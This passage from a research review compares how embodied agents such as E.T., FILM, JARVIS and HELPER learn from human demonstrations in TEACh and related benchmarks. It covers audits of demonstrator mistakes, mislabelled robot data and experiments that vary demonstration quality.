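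TfD mostly avoids the problem because it tests the finished chore. Fiddling with a knife halfway through a session leaves no trace in the final state of the kitchen, and the agent doesn't have to guess when the person stopped to type. A machine left on at the very end could still count if the test compares the room with its state at the end of the human session, as Padmakumar and colleagues describe, but it would not count under the description that Min and colleagues give.

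### When a wasted action has a purpose

Min and colleagues suggest that misunderstanding, boredom or curiosity may explain the odd behaviour they found, but say the reason isn't always clear. The recordings contain images, actions and messages, none of which establishes the motive.

The navigation count is the weakest evidence of error. More than half of its instances contain a turn right followed by a turn left. A Follower sees only what is in front of them, so they would turn and turn back to check what is beside them. Interaction no-ops are harder to explain as looking around, but many could be corrections, because Padmakumar and colleagues list difficulty in placing objects, a quirk of the simulator, among the common causes of failed sessions. For example, a Follower might set a mug down badly and pick it up to try again. This could be useful for an agent to learn, provided it learns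 to do it only after a bad placement.

An action that is later undone can even be essential. In *BAP v2*, Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied recordings from a Minecraft building game in which one player (the Architect) describes a structure by text chat and another (the Builder) makes it from coloured blocks. The Builder can place a new block only on the ground or against an existing block, so making a block float requires placing a temporary support, attaching the block to it and then removing the support. A rule that flagged every placement later undone would mark the support as waste, although the Builder had no other way to follow the instruction.

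Extra walking raises a similar difficulty. *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (Thomason, Murray and colleagues, 2019) introduced CVDN, a dataset of 2,050 conversations in which a Navigator searches a simulated house for a room while an Oracle answers questions about the route. The Navigators took 25.0 steps on average, 44 per cent more than the 17.4 taken by a program that computed the shortest path. However, the program knew where the room was, while the Navigators had only a hint such as "The goal room contains a plant". They also tended to walk past the point the Oracle had described, guessing from the layout of the house. Those extra steps depart from the latest instruction, but many of them probably helped the Navigators reach the goal.

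### Repairs and mistakes in other dialogues

Two CVDN researchers read 100 randomly chosen conversations, each with at least one question and answer, and marked the features of every message. They found conversational repair, in which a speaker tries to correct a mistake, in 12.5 per cent of conversations. It occurred in 3.4 per cent of the Oracles' messages and 1.6 per cent of the Navigators'. Their agreement across all features was 0.738 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

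The 12.5 per cent is lower than every fault rate in the TEACh table, where the lowest is 13.6 per cent for unrelated objects in unseen rooms, but the two audits count different things. In the example Thomason and colleagues give, an Oracle apologises for saying left instead of right. The mistake is in the dialogue, and the Navigator may or may not have acted on it. The count omits mistakes that nobody noticed and wrong turns that the Navigator corrected without comment. A repaired instruction also creates a difficulty for an agent that reads the whole conversation, because the wrong direction is still in the text.

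The Minecraft audit comes closer to measuring whether the demonstrator did what the dialogue asked. Jayannavar and colleagues checked all 1,616 test items, each consisting of a conversation so far and the blocks that the Builder then placed or removed. One expert judged the items that began with an empty board. Two of ten trained students judged each of the other items, and the expert settled disagreements. The annotators went through each game in order so that later events wouldn't influence their judgement. They decided whether it was clear what the Builder should do next and, if so, whether the resulting structure was correct.

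In 418 of the 1,616 items, or 26 per cent, it wasn't clear whether the Builder's structure was correct. Sometimes the Builder had moved blocks without any new instruction, and sometimes the Architect had asked for a rectangle without giving its size or colour. Among the remaining 1,198 items, the structure was wrong in 192, or 16 per cent. Many of these were unfinished because Architects often interrupted to add a detail or just to approve. In 149 of the 192, the Builder later built a correct structure, and the researchers used it instead. They removed the other 43 along with the unclear items, which left 1,155.

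The 26 per cent for Minecraft is close to the hand count for TEACh, but the causes differ. An unclear item in Minecraft can be entirely the Architect's fault, while the TEACh figure concerns Followers whose actions didn't match what the Commander had said. The effect on the training data is similar, because such examples in both datasets pair a conversation with actions that nobody could have worked out from it.

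Jayannavar and colleagues also handle slips differently in scoring. They cancel every action that the Builder undoes within the same item, and compare only the net actions that remain. If a Builder drops a red block by accident, removes it and places a blue one, the only net action is placing the blue block. Let $A_M$ be the model's set of net actions and $A_H$ the human's. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A_M \cap A_H|}{|A_M| + |A_H|}$$

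taken over the test items as a whole. Where an instruction left the position open, as in 84 items that start from an empty board, they shift and rotate the model's structure to find the best match before scoring it. EDH also ignores slips that leave no change behind. The important difference is that the Minecraft team checked whether the human's final structure was a correct answer in the first place. They did this only for the test items, however, so the 3,709 original training items still contain whatever mistakes the Builders made.

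### Wrong labels in robot datasets

Large robot datasets seldom contain conversations. They usually pair each demonstration with one written instruction, so the nearest equivalent of misaligned intent is an instruction that doesn't match the demonstration. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot picking up a bottle under the label "Place bottle in box". Checks on movement quality tend to miss this fault because the movement itself is fine. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) is a dataset of two-armed robots controlled remotely by people, and its developers expected tiredness and distraction to affect the operators. Staff review each recording against twelve criteria, such as unintended contact and irregular motion, and discard or re-record the bad ones. This should remove many fumbles, but a smooth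 movement with the wrong label could pass most of the criteria.

Some labels contain no usable instruction. *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports crowd-sourced robot recordings with labels such as "Test run" and "lerobot_test". In another dataset, the team found only 104 different instructions for 39,350 recordings. Repeated labels can be correct, since people may have performed the same task hundreds of times, but they give a network little practice with the varied ways people ask for things. The team had a vision-language model write new instructions, which raised the share of unique labels across its robot data from 22 to 46 per cent. That share measures variety and doesn't show whether the new labels are correct.

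Machine-written labels also contain errors, at rates that vary widely. For *CAST* (2025), 11 people judged 440 labels that a model had written for robot navigation recordings. They accepted 60 per cent of the labels describing what the robot did and 70 per cent of those describing something it could have done instead. *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026) reports that 290 of 300 machine-written instructions were accurate, but these described videos of people, whose actions a model may recognise more easily. *InstructVLA* (2025) reports that GPT-4o labelled robot recordings much less reliably when it saw three images without the original human instruction. In one case it mistook the robot's arm for a bread roll, and in another it reversed the order of events. *MolmoAct2* does give its model the original instruction, but this can't help much when the instruction is "Test run".

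Holk and colleagues built a method for finding wrong labels automatically. For each recording, it finds the 30 most similar recordings by camera view or joint movement, and measures the distance to the average recording of each task. If most of the similar recordings have a different label, the method flags the instruction as suspect and proposes a replacement. It gives less weight to any camera or sensor whose evidence is ambiguous. The researchers deliberately assigned wrong labels to 30 per cent of 2,980 real-robot demonstrations, and the method found 99.2 per cent of the wrong labels. Because they chose the error rate, the test doesn't measure how common such errors are in practice. They leave large datasets with naturally occurring errors to future work.

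This method would be hard to apply to TEACh. It requires a fixed list of tasks with many recordings of each, whereas almost every household conversation is different. It might flag a Follower who tidies the kitchen during a coffee task, since the type of chore is known. It would be less likely to flag one who slices the tomato before anyone mentions it, because other people making the same salad also slice tomatoes.

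### From recordings to a trained agent

These audits describe recordings, so they can't show whether an agent trained on those recordings will repeat the faults. The TEACh counts also don't give the probability that behaviour cloning would train an agent to match, which is how often people who have just put down an object immediately pick it up again in situations that the network can't distinguish. The counts do provide a baseline, because the same program can measure how often a trained agent does this on the same tasks. People put an object down and immediately picked it up again in 27.8 per cent of validation instances in seen rooms and 28.3 per cent in unseen rooms.

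## End-to-end and modular agents on the same household dialogues

Min and colleagues applied their fault-counting rules to three agents, E.T., Symbiote and FILM, on EDH tasks. E.T. had learned to copy every recorded action, whereas Symbiote and FILM had learned more abstract descriptions of the chores. Later systems have higher success rates than all three, but the fault counts still help show which designs copy people's mistakes.

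### How the three agents work

E.T. trains on two equally weighted cloning losses, one for the action and one for the object category. Padmakumar and colleagues tried six versions, which differed in whether the loss also covered the actions in the history and whether the network started from weights learned on ALFRED. They kept E.T.'s ALFRED-trained vision models unchanged. In testing, an episode ends when E.T. predicts Stop, reaches 1,000 steps or has 30 failed actions.

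Symbiote's language component is T5, a language model pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned to predict, from the chat and earlier actions, the list of subgoals that the human went on to complete. The other components carry out these subgoals. An object detector, fine-tuned on TEACh's training rooms, finds objects in each image, and a depth model estimates how far away they are so the agent can place them on a map. If the agent needs a mug that isn't on the map yet, it heads for the edge of the explored area. Once the mug appears, a path-planning algorithm called the fast marching method computes the distance to it from each free point on the map, and the agent moves to points with smaller and smaller distances.

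Min and colleagues reworked FILM's language component to read dialogue. It outputs tasks and their arguments instead of steps. In TfD it does this for the whole conversation, and in EDH only for the next thing to do. They also retrained the mapping component, because TEACh's camera has a different height and angle from ALFRED's.

### The agents' faults

The table shows, for each fault, the share of EDH tasks in unseen rooms where it occurred at least once. The first column gives the rate for the people who recorded those tasks.

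| Fault | Humans | E.T. | Symbiote | FILM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting an object down and picking it up again | 28.3% | 47.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Opening and closing the same object | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Switching the same object off and on | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Any of these no-ops | 30.6% | 48.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Handling an unrelated object | 13.6% | 20.3% | 30.6% | 12.1% |

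Results were similar in seen rooms, where E.T. had no-ops in 46.2 per cent of its tasks, Symbiote in 5.1 per cent and FILM in none. FILM had none because of its hand-written rules, so its result isn't evidence about learning.

Symbiote's low rate is more surprising, because its subgoals can express a put-down followed by a pick-up. Something besides the interface must have removed most of these pairs. One possibility is that T5 usually wrote the most likely list, which would leave out any mistake that only a minority of people made at a given point. Another is that T5 writes its list all at once, while E.T. chooses one action at a time with its own latest mistake as part of the input, so one mistake can lead directly to another. Min and colleagues did not test either explanation, and the dataset's subgoal lists may also omit some of what people did.

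The order of the two learned planners reverses for unrelated objects. Symbiote handled an unrelated object in 30.6 per cent of tasks, more than twice the human rate and about one and a half times E.T.'s. An interface that names objects can't exclude wrong ones, which explains why such errors survive but not why Symbiote made far more of them than its demonstrators did. Part of the reason may be that T5 chooses objects from text without seeing the room. Once T5 lists the wrong object, the rest of the system will search for it and pick it up.

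FILM also handled unrelated objects in 12.1 per cent of tasks, although it doesn't learn from people's individual grasps. Its errors probably came from misread conversations and misidentified objects. E.T. could make similar errors, so not all of its 20.3 per cent can be attributed to copying. The comparison therefore supports Min and colleagues' argument for no-ops but not for object choice, which depends more on the kind of modular agent than on whether the agent is modular.

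### Whether E.T. amplifies the fault

E.T. put an object down and immediately picked it up again in 47.1 per cent of tasks in unseen rooms. People did so in 28.3 per cent of the same tasks. They also did so in 25.1 per cent of the training demonstrations, but that comparison is weaker because the tasks may differ.

That alone doesn't show that E.T. was more inclined to make the mistake. A longer episode offers more chances for the fault to occur at least once. People needed about 20 actions for an average EDH task, while E.T. could continue for 1,000. Suppose that every stretch of activity carries the same small risk of this no-op for people and for E.T. If E.T.'s episodes contain $k$ times as many chances, then

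$$1 - 0.471 = (1 - 0.283)^k$$

which gives $k \approx 1.9$. Episodes with about twice as many chances would produce the whole difference without any amplification.

E.T.'s episodes could easily have been that long. In EDH, its success rate in unseen rooms falls from 7.8 to 0.9 per cent after the adjustment for episode length. Part of the fall occurs because the adjusted average gives more weight to tasks with long demonstrations, where success is rarer. But Symbiote's rate falls from 10.1 to 1.2 per cent and FILM's from 10.2 to 1.0, so the modular agents seem to have been just as slow, and they hardly ever produced no-ops. Length alone therefore can't explain the gap between the designs, although a modular agent may spend its extra steps exploring, when it has nothing to put down.

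The rarer faults are further evidence that episode length is not the only explanation. People switched something off and on in 1.6 per cent of tasks. If E.T. had copied them faithfully over episodes with 1.9 times as many chances, it should have done so in about 3 per cent. It did so in 0.1 per cent, or about two tasks out of 2,157. An agent that always takes the most likely action would repeat common slips and drop rare ones, roughly as E.T. did. E.T. may also have reached a switch less often than people did, because it failed most of its tasks.

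One could settle the matter by measuring what share of the agent's put-downs were immediately followed by a pick-up, and comparing it with the share for people. Cutting each of E.T.'s episodes to the length of the matching human one would also help. Min and colleagues report neither comparison. They do report loops of ten or more repetitions, which are hard to explain without some amplification after the first slip. Such loops can also run for a long time, because putting down and picking up both succeed in the simulator and so don't count towards the limit of 30 failures.

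### Success rates

Symbiote and FILM succeeded slightly more often than E.T. in unseen rooms:

| Agent | EDH success | EDH goal conditions | TfD success | TfD goal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E.T. | 7.8% | 9.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Symbiote | 10.1% | 17.2% | not tested | not tested |
| FILM | 10.2% | 18.3% | 2.9% | 6.1% |

The EDH gap probably understates the modular agents' advantage. E.T.'s figures match the best results from the six versions that Padmakumar and colleagues trained, with one version matching in seen rooms and another in unseen rooms. Across the six, success on the unseen validation set ranged from 4.3 to 7.8 per cent. The version that reached 7.8 per cent scored only 3.9 per cent on the separate test set, the lowest of the six. EDH also requires an agent to reproduce some of people's unnecessary changes. This should favour an agent trained to copy people, yet E.T.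 still came last.

In TfD, E.T.'s 0.5 per cent success rate amounts to about 3 of 612 chores, and FILM's 2.9 per cent to about 18. Min and colleagues attribute E.T.'s drop to copied errors and a failure to capture the high-level meaning of the task. Task length must also account for much of it. If object handling makes up the same proportion of steps in TfD as in EDH, a whole chore involves about 31 object-handling steps, compared with an average of five in EDH. An agent that succeeds at each step 93 per cent of the time would complete five in a row about 70 per cent of the time, but 31 only about 10 per cent of the time. FILM's success rate also fell by more than two thirds between EDH and TfD, although it never produced a no-op.

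E.T. passed 38.2 per cent of ALFRED's test tasks in seen rooms but only 8.6 per cent in unseen ones. A planning program produced ALFRED's demonstrations, so this gap also suggests that human mistakes were only part of E.T.'s trouble.

### How much the agents use the dialogue

An agent that barely uses a conversation can't follow or deliberately go against the intent expressed in it. Padmakumar and colleagues tested how much E.T. used the dialogue by removing parts of its input. In unseen rooms, it passed 3.9 per cent of EDH validation tasks with images but no dialogue and 2.4 per cent with dialogue but no images, compared with 1.3 per cent for the random agent. The six complete versions did significantly better than the vision-only agent in unseen rooms but not in seen ones. On coffee tasks in seen rooms, the vision-only agent had a higher success rate (17.4 per cent) than any complete version,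 though it probably completed only one more task than the best of them. Padmakumar and colleagues concluded that the models gained little from the language.

This complicates the explanation of misaligned behaviour. An agent that does what people usually do in kitchens will often act against the conversation, whether or not its demonstrators did, so correcting every misaligned recording might not help it much.

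Min and colleagues also studied query utterances, which are questions whose answers are needed to act. If a mug is in a closed cupboard, the Follower can ask where it is, and the agent has to use the answer recorded in the chat. They couldn't identify all such questions automatically, so they chose tasks in which the human had taken a relevant object out of something that was closed at the start. These made up 23.1 per cent of EDH tasks in seen rooms and 25.3 per cent in unseen rooms. They then measured ordinary success separately from success that used the information in the answer. An agent that is told about a fork in the cabinet but takes another from the table can complete the task without meeting the second measure.

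None of the three agents succeeded using the answer in either type of room. On the ordinary measure, E.T. passed 2.4 per cent of these tasks in unseen rooms, FILM 1.3 per cent and Symbiote none. A quarter of the unseen-room tasks is about 546, and an agent with a true success rate above 0.6 per cent would be unlikely to fail all of them.

Min and colleagues infer that the agents ignored the instructions, but the result doesn't quite establish this. To succeed, an agent must also reach the cupboard, open it, recognise the mug and complete the rest of the task, and all three agents were poor at this. Partial credit makes Min and colleagues' reading more plausible, since the agents met almost none of the goal conditions by using an answer. The only score above zero was E.T.'s 0.5 per cent in unseen rooms. The selection rule is also indirect, and some of these tasks may contain no question at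 all, because a Follower may have opened the cupboard on a guess or the Commander may have volunteered the location. Still, moving from copied actions to subgoals or task types did not measurably improve this part of dialogue understanding.

### Other differences between the agents

The three agents differ in more than their supervision. E.T. used vision models trained on another benchmark's images, while Symbiote's detector and FILM's mapping component were trained further for TEACh. Unlike E.T.'s language encoder, T5 had learned from large amounts of general text. Symbiote and FILM also had maps and exploration methods that they did not learn from demonstrations.

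In *Multimodal Contextualized Plan Prediction for Embodied Task Completion*, İnan, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023) came closer to changing only the supervision. They kept E.T.'s architecture but removed all movements from its training data, leaving only steps that handle objects, such as picking up a potato. For each step the network predicted, a rule-based executor selected the nearest object of the right type, took the shortest route to it and attempted the action. This version passed more EDH tasks than the original E.T., but the executor got its routes from the simulator's navigation graph, which the original agent can't use. The higher score could come from the more abstract training data, the executor's extra information or both.

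İnan and colleagues also tested a language model that wrote the whole plan from the chat without seeing the room. It used the same executors as their other planners but was the only one that failed to beat the original E.T. results. A subgoal interface with near-perfect navigation is apparently not enough if the planner can't see, for example, what is in the sink. They concluded that planning and execution probably depend on each other and that fully separating them may be a mistake.

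In *JARVIS*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built a modular agent and replaced its parts with perfect substitutes one at a time. They fine-tuned the language model BART to predict subgoals, which they derived from people's actions by a fixed rule. Picking up a cup becomes "PickUp Cup", and any movement before it becomes navigation to the cup. Hand-written checks then repair impossible plans, for example by adding "PickUp knife" before a slicing step. These checks wouldn't remove a pointless put-down and pick-up, because those steps are possible. When the target isn't on the map, a behaviour-cloned network based on E.T. chooses the movements.

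| Version of JARVIS | EDH success, unseen | TfD success, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 15.8% | 1.8% |
| Own plan, with direct teleporting to each target | 18.8% | 10.2% |
| Human subgoals, with its own vision and movement | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Human subgoals and perfect vision | 60.9% | 12.6% |
| No cloned network, random places searched instead | 15.7% | 1.8% |

In EDH, giving JARVIS the human's actual subgoals nearly doubled its success. Some of this gain may come from the scoring, because the human's subgoals include the unnecessary changes that EDH requires. In TfD, which covers whole chores, the same subgoals made no difference, while teleporting increased success more than fivefold. The main obstacle there was finding and reaching objects, which has little to do with copied mistakes.

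Removing the cloned network hardly changed the success rate in unseen rooms, but it lowered the length-adjusted score in EDH from 2.6 to 1.6 per cent. Successful episodes were shorter with the network, so it had apparently learned something useful about where to look. The agent used it only until the target appeared on the map, which may have limited the harm from its errors.

Zheng and colleagues also trained JARVIS and E.T. on just ten examples of each kind of chore. E.T.'s EDH success in unseen rooms was 6.0 per cent, compared with 6.1 per cent when trained on the full dataset, so the thousands of additional human demonstrations did very little for it there. In seen rooms, its success fell from 8.4 to 6.1 per cent with the smaller training set. JARVIS fell from 15.8 to 13.7 per cent in unseen rooms but stayed well ahead of E.T. The team also saw E.T. get stuck in corners or circle repeatedly,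 which JARVIS rarely did. Min and colleagues did not count movement loops like these, only loops with objects.

### The cost of hand-written parts

A modular agent avoids copying some human habits because its developers write part of its behaviour. Writing it takes work, and the result can be wrong or incomplete. Padmakumar and colleagues explored how much hand-written behaviour could achieve in TEACh's third test, Two-Agent Task Completion, in which one agent plays the Commander and another the Follower.

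The Commander and the Follower both used hand-written rules, with no learning. When the Follower asked what to do next, the Commander looked up the unfinished part of the chore, computed a route and sent a message consisting only of action names, such as "Forward Forward TurnRight". For object-handling actions, it added the exact point on the screen to select. The Follower only had to split the message into words and execute them, which removed nearly all the difficulty of understanding language and recognising objects.

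After about 150 hours of engineering, the pair completed 24.4 per cent of chores. It completed 54.6 per cent of coffee chores and just over half of the chores in several cleaning and tidying categories, but only 1.6 per cent of salads. The team never produced working rules for boiling a potato or for making toast, a sandwich or breakfast, so the pair scored zero on those. Padmakumar and colleagues concluded that a planner-based solution was not reasonable for TEACh, although it had been for ALFRED.

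The 24.4 per cent isn't comparable with the EDH or TfD scores, because the Commander in this test has access to the state of the task and can look up objects. It does show how quickly written rules fail as chores become more varied, even with that help. The problem is milder for FILM and JARVIS because they learn to interpret the dialogue and use rules only for the later stages. In the same two-agent test, JARVIS completed 16.4 per cent of chores in unseen rooms when its Commander could supply the target's location and outline, and 1.2 per cent when the Commander could supply neither. E.T. completed none in any version of the test.

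### From human subgoals to prompted language models

DANLI, another modular system from 2022, fine-tunes a language model to predict people's subgoals, then uses a symbolic planner to turn each one into actions. Its developers wrote the error recovery by hand. Symbiote, JARVIS and DANLI all learn their plans from what people did, including any unnecessary steps that can be expressed as subgoals.

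Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*, removed this step. Their system, HELPER, prompts GPT-4 to write a short program from the dialogue, using functions such as "go to" and "pick up". A memory holds pairs of dialogues and programs, and HELPER adds the three closest matches to the prompt as examples. The planner was not trained on TEACh's demonstrations, although the team fine-tuned the object detector and the depth model on its rooms. An executor builds a map, checks that each action is possible and uses GPT-4 to suggest where to search for missing objects. If an action fails, a vision-language model picks the likely reason from a list and GPT-4 writes a correction.

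HELPER completed 13.7 per cent of TfD chores in unseen rooms, compared with 8.0 per cent for DANLI. *HELPER-X* (Sarch, Somani and colleagues, 2024) extended the memory to cover four benchmarks, and one version reached 14.5 per cent with only 11 examples from TEACh, while the supervised systems had 1,482 training demonstrations. HELPER reached 10.5 per cent with ALFRED's instructions and examples in place of TEACh's, so it did better than DANLI even when its planner had seen no TEACh examples. ECLAIR, which was trained on TEACh, reached 13.2 per cent, so a system that learns from the recordings can score close to HELPER.

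| System | What its planner learns from the TEACh recordings | EDH, unseen | TfD, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.T. | Every action | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| Symbiote | Subgoals | 10.1% | not reported |
| FILM | Task types and arguments | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| JARVIS | Subgoals | 15.8% | 1.8% |
| DANLI | Subgoals | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| HELPER | Nothing beyond a few examples in its prompt | 17.4% | 13.7% |
| HELPER-X | Nothing beyond a few examples in its prompt | not reported | 14.5% |

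These scores are roughly comparable, since all the agents work from camera images on the same validation tasks, but they don't isolate the effect of imitation, because GPT-4 is a far stronger language model than the ones that DANLI and JARVIS fine-tune. With the weaker GPT-3.5, HELPER's TfD success fell from 13.7 to 9.5 per cent, most of the way to DANLI's score. The only end-to-end agent in the table is E.T., a small network from 2021, so we can't tell from these results how a modern vision-language-action model trained on the same recordings would do.

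HELPER beat DANLI by less than half a percentage point in EDH but by almost six points in TfD. Learning people's subgoals could explain this pattern if it helps an agent reproduce unnecessary changes that EDH counts as correct. The difference in length between the two tests could also explain it, if HELPER recovers better from the failures that accumulate over a whole chore.

Avoiding imitation hasn't made these agents efficient. After adjustment for episode length, HELPER's TfD score is 1.6 per cent, half of DANLI's 3.2 per cent. Perfect depth information raised HELPER's adjusted score to 2.9 per cent. Sarch and colleagues explain that errors in its depth estimates for distant objects had made it spend extra time mapping and steering round obstacles. The resulting wandering might look like a Follower's, but HELPER didn't learn it from demonstrations.

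### Newer scores and perfect perception

The 2025 paper *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* reports 31.2 per cent TfD success in unseen rooms, more than twice HELPER-X's score. In its system, CMFR, GPT-4o writes a plan from the dialogue without any examples. When a step fails, the model checks whether the step matters, whether something else must happen first and whether there is a workaround. If the agent finishes the plan but the chore is incomplete, the model makes one last attempt to identify what is missing. The simulator reports that the chore is incomplete, whereas in a home the user would have to notice and tell the robot.

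CMFR also takes its information about objects directly from the simulator, so its score doesn't belong in the table above. HELPER's paper reports 30.2 per cent in unseen rooms with perfect perception, almost the same as CMFR's score, but HELPER was also given the true reason for each failure and allowed 50 failed actions instead of 30. When the CMFR team reran HELPER with perfect perception in seen rooms, it scored 17.1 per cent, compared with 36.5 per cent for CMFR. DANLI, rerun in the same way, scored 4.4 per cent, slightly below its original 5.0. The team warns that the systems use different rules for positioning the agent and that comparisons need caution. The more reliable comparison is with a version of CMFR that has the same plans and executor but no failure recovery, which scored 22.1 per cent in unseen rooms. MSI, which builds on HELPER and learns from the agent's past experience,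 scored 14.5 per cent without perfect perception.

CMFR is also the best sign that an agent can now use some of what people say about locations. If the dialogue says the potato is in the fridge, GPT-4o records this while planning. When the agent can't find the potato, the search component sends it to open the fridge. Without this component, success in seen rooms fell from 36.5 to 31.5 per cent, or from about 66 to 57 of 181 chores. The three agents from 2022 had no successes that depended on an answer in the chat. But the two results use different measures, and CMFR has an advantage in recognising the potato once the fridge is open.

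HELPER-X also asks questions in another benchmark, DialFRED. It chooses when to ask, and a simulated helper answers fixed types of question about an object's location, appearance or direction. Asking raised one version's success rate in unseen rooms from 16.5 to 19.0 per cent. In TEACh, the agent must instead find the relevant answer in a conversation between two people whose messages often overlapped.

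Finding objects remains difficult even for CMFR. In seen rooms, 41.1 per cent of its failed steps failed because the agent couldn't find an object, and 32.2 per cent because it was standing in the wrong place or facing the wrong way. The CMFR team tested only on TfD because EDH penalises an agent for not reproducing a person's incidental changes, an objection Min and colleagues had already raised.

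In 2026, *Functional Cache Grafting* moved further away from human recordings. Its agent also writes programs, but after each successful task it splits the program into functions and saves them with the language model's internal computations for them. For a new task, it combines saved functions and rewrites only the parts that cause errors. It therefore reuses material from its own successful runs instead of a Follower's. Across TEACh, two other benchmarks and real robot tasks, the paper reports an average success rate 18.3 per cent higher than that of a method that reuses saved computations for whole documents. That average covers several benchmarks and changing scenarios, so it can't be compared directly with the TfD scores.

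## Experiments that vary the quality of the demonstrations

Keeping the learner fixed and changing only the demonstrations tests the effect of bad demonstrations more directly than comparing E.T. with Symbiote and FILM does.

### Human and planner endpoints

Thomason and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on CVDN, their house-search conversations between a Navigator and an Oracle. They divided the conversations into 7,415 instances, each pairing the dialogue so far with the walk that followed. They then trained the same network to head for one of three endpoints:

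- **Planner:** the end of the shortest-path route that the Oracle had just seen and described, which was at most five steps long.
- **Human:** the place where the Navigator stopped.
- **Mixed:** the human's endpoint if the human's path had passed through the planner's endpoint, and the planner's endpoint otherwise.

The score is the number of metres by which the agent reduces its distance to the goal. The table gives results in test houses that the network had never seen. It also includes results for versions of the network with some inputs removed and for a program that always walks straight to the chosen endpoint.

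| Agent | Planner | Human | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1.25 m | 2.11 m | 2.35 m |
| Network with dialogue only | 1.51 m | 1.20 m | 1.40 m |
| Network with neither dialogue nor images | 0.13 m | 0.80 m | 0.52 m |
| Direct walk to the endpoint | 8.06 m | 8.48 m | 9.76 m |

Training on human endpoints probably worked better than training on the planner's because people walked further. They took 6.6 steps on average after an exchange, while the planner's routes averaged 4.4 because of the five-step limit. Results from the network with no dialogue or images support this explanation. That network could learn little except general habits, such as how long to keep moving, yet human endpoints still gave it an advantage of 0.67 m, compared with 0.86 m for the full network. Some of the gap may also come from the training settings, because agents trained on planner endpoints could take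 at most 20 actions per episode and those trained on human endpoints could take 60.

The planner's endpoints matched the dialogue better because the Oracle was describing that route, which may be why the network that received only dialogue did better with them. The mixed rule combines the two advantages. If the Navigator passed through the planner's endpoint, they had evidently gone the way the Oracle described, so the rule keeps their whole walk. Otherwise, it uses the described route. Fewer of the resulting examples led away from the goal. The rule is crude because it also discards the walk of a Navigator who found a good way round the planner's endpoint, and it needs a planner that is given the goal's location.

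During training the agent carried out its own predicted actions, and the correct answer at each step was the next move on the shortest path from its current position to the human's endpoint. The agent therefore practised recovering from its own mistakes, as in DAgger, rather than learning by pure behaviour cloning. Only the endpoint came from the human, so the human's detours never became training targets. The experiment tests the effect of poorly chosen destinations, which are closer to misaligned intent than to no-ops.

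With a later network, planner endpoints gave better results than human ones in unseen test houses. *Vision-Dialog Navigation by Exploring Cross-modal Memory* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent with memories of earlier dialogue and views, trained on the same three sets of endpoints. In the unseen houses, it progressed 2.69 m with planner endpoints, 2.26 m with human ones and 2.95 m with the mixture. The planner score was more than double that of the earlier network, while the human score had barely changed. One possible reason is that this agent chose its next viewpoint directly and spent no actions on turning, so a limit on actions would have mattered less. In houses used for training, human endpoints still gave more progress than planner ones, at 6.14 m compared with 5.47 m.

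*VISITRON* (Shrivastava, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes the typical ranking in research on CVDN as mixed data first, then planner, then human. The original advantage of human data over planner data therefore seems to have depended partly on the learner, while the mixed endpoints gave the best results with both networks.

### Robot demonstrations of uneven quality

The best-known early study of demonstration quality in robot manipulation is robomimic, which Mandlekar and colleagues released in 2021. They graded human operators by skill so that researchers could train the same algorithm on demonstrations from better and worse operators. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* bases its point about quality and coverage on this study. Grading by operator makes quality and coverage hard to separate, because an operator who makes no mistakes never demonstrates how to recover from one.

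*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) grades 5,000 demonstrations that crowd workers recorded by controlling a simulated robot arm. The workers sometimes hesitated or took needless detours when moving objects. The team trained three vision-language-action models on these recordings, then trained each further on 354 demonstrations of 24 target tasks. They tested every version on 1,200 trials.

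They graded each recording by measuring progress over the ten frames starting at each step. Before the gripper touched the object, progress meant getting closer to it, and afterwards it meant moving the object towards its goal. A demonstration's quality is the share of its steps for which this progress was positive. Three people also marked the unproductive stretches in 50 demonstrations. The rank correlation between their judgements and this share was 0.53, where 1 would mean the same ordering.

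The team then kept the best half of the data and compared it with a random half. Selecting whole demonstrations by quality raised success by 1.1 percentage points for the model SmolVLA and by 5.8 for X-VLA. Selecting individual steps raised it by 3.1 and 2.6 points, respectively. Selecting steps with an alternative measure of progress, which agreed better with the human judges (0.61), raised success by 3.2 points for SmolVLA but lowered it by 3.0 for X-VLA.

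These gains are hard to distinguish from chance. For X-VLA, randomly chosen steps beat randomly chosen whole demonstrations by 3.6 points, although neither selection used information about quality. Random steps come from many more recordings, so variety may have mattered as much as quality. Two of the models gained much more from having the data at all. Training on all 5,000 recordings, hesitations included, raised X-VLA's success rate from 6.2 to 25.8 per cent and that of the third model, $\pi_{0.5}$, from 8.8 to 57.4 per cent. SmolVLA's rose only from 2.5 to 5.1 per cent.

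Yan and colleagues also trained on all the recordings, adding a tag from 1 to 5 to each instruction to indicate the recording's quality, and requested quality 5 in testing. Across three training runs for each of the three models, tagging beat plain cloning in six of nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. They also tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on a physical robot, with a larger set of simulated recordings. Plain cloning on that set raised success from 9.6 to 31.7 per cent. Adding the tags raised it to 32.5 per cent, or two more successes in 240 trials.

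A measure of immediate progress can also penalise useful behaviour, and Yan and colleagues warn that theirs may undervalue preparation and recovery. *RESample* (2025) argues that successful demonstrations contain too little corrective behaviour, so a small grasping error can take a robot into situations for which it has almost no training. It adds recordings in which the robot deviates from the task and then recovers. Deleting every stretch without progress from a dataset could make the shortage of corrective behaviour worse.

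*Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) keeps all the data. It links recorded situations into a graph, finds the fewest remaining steps from each to success, and gives more weight to actions that reduce this number. A good recovery therefore gets more weight than a detour. The method reached 91 per cent success on four manipulation tasks after a few rounds, but each round also added new robot attempts and human interventions, so the result can't be attributed to the weighting alone.

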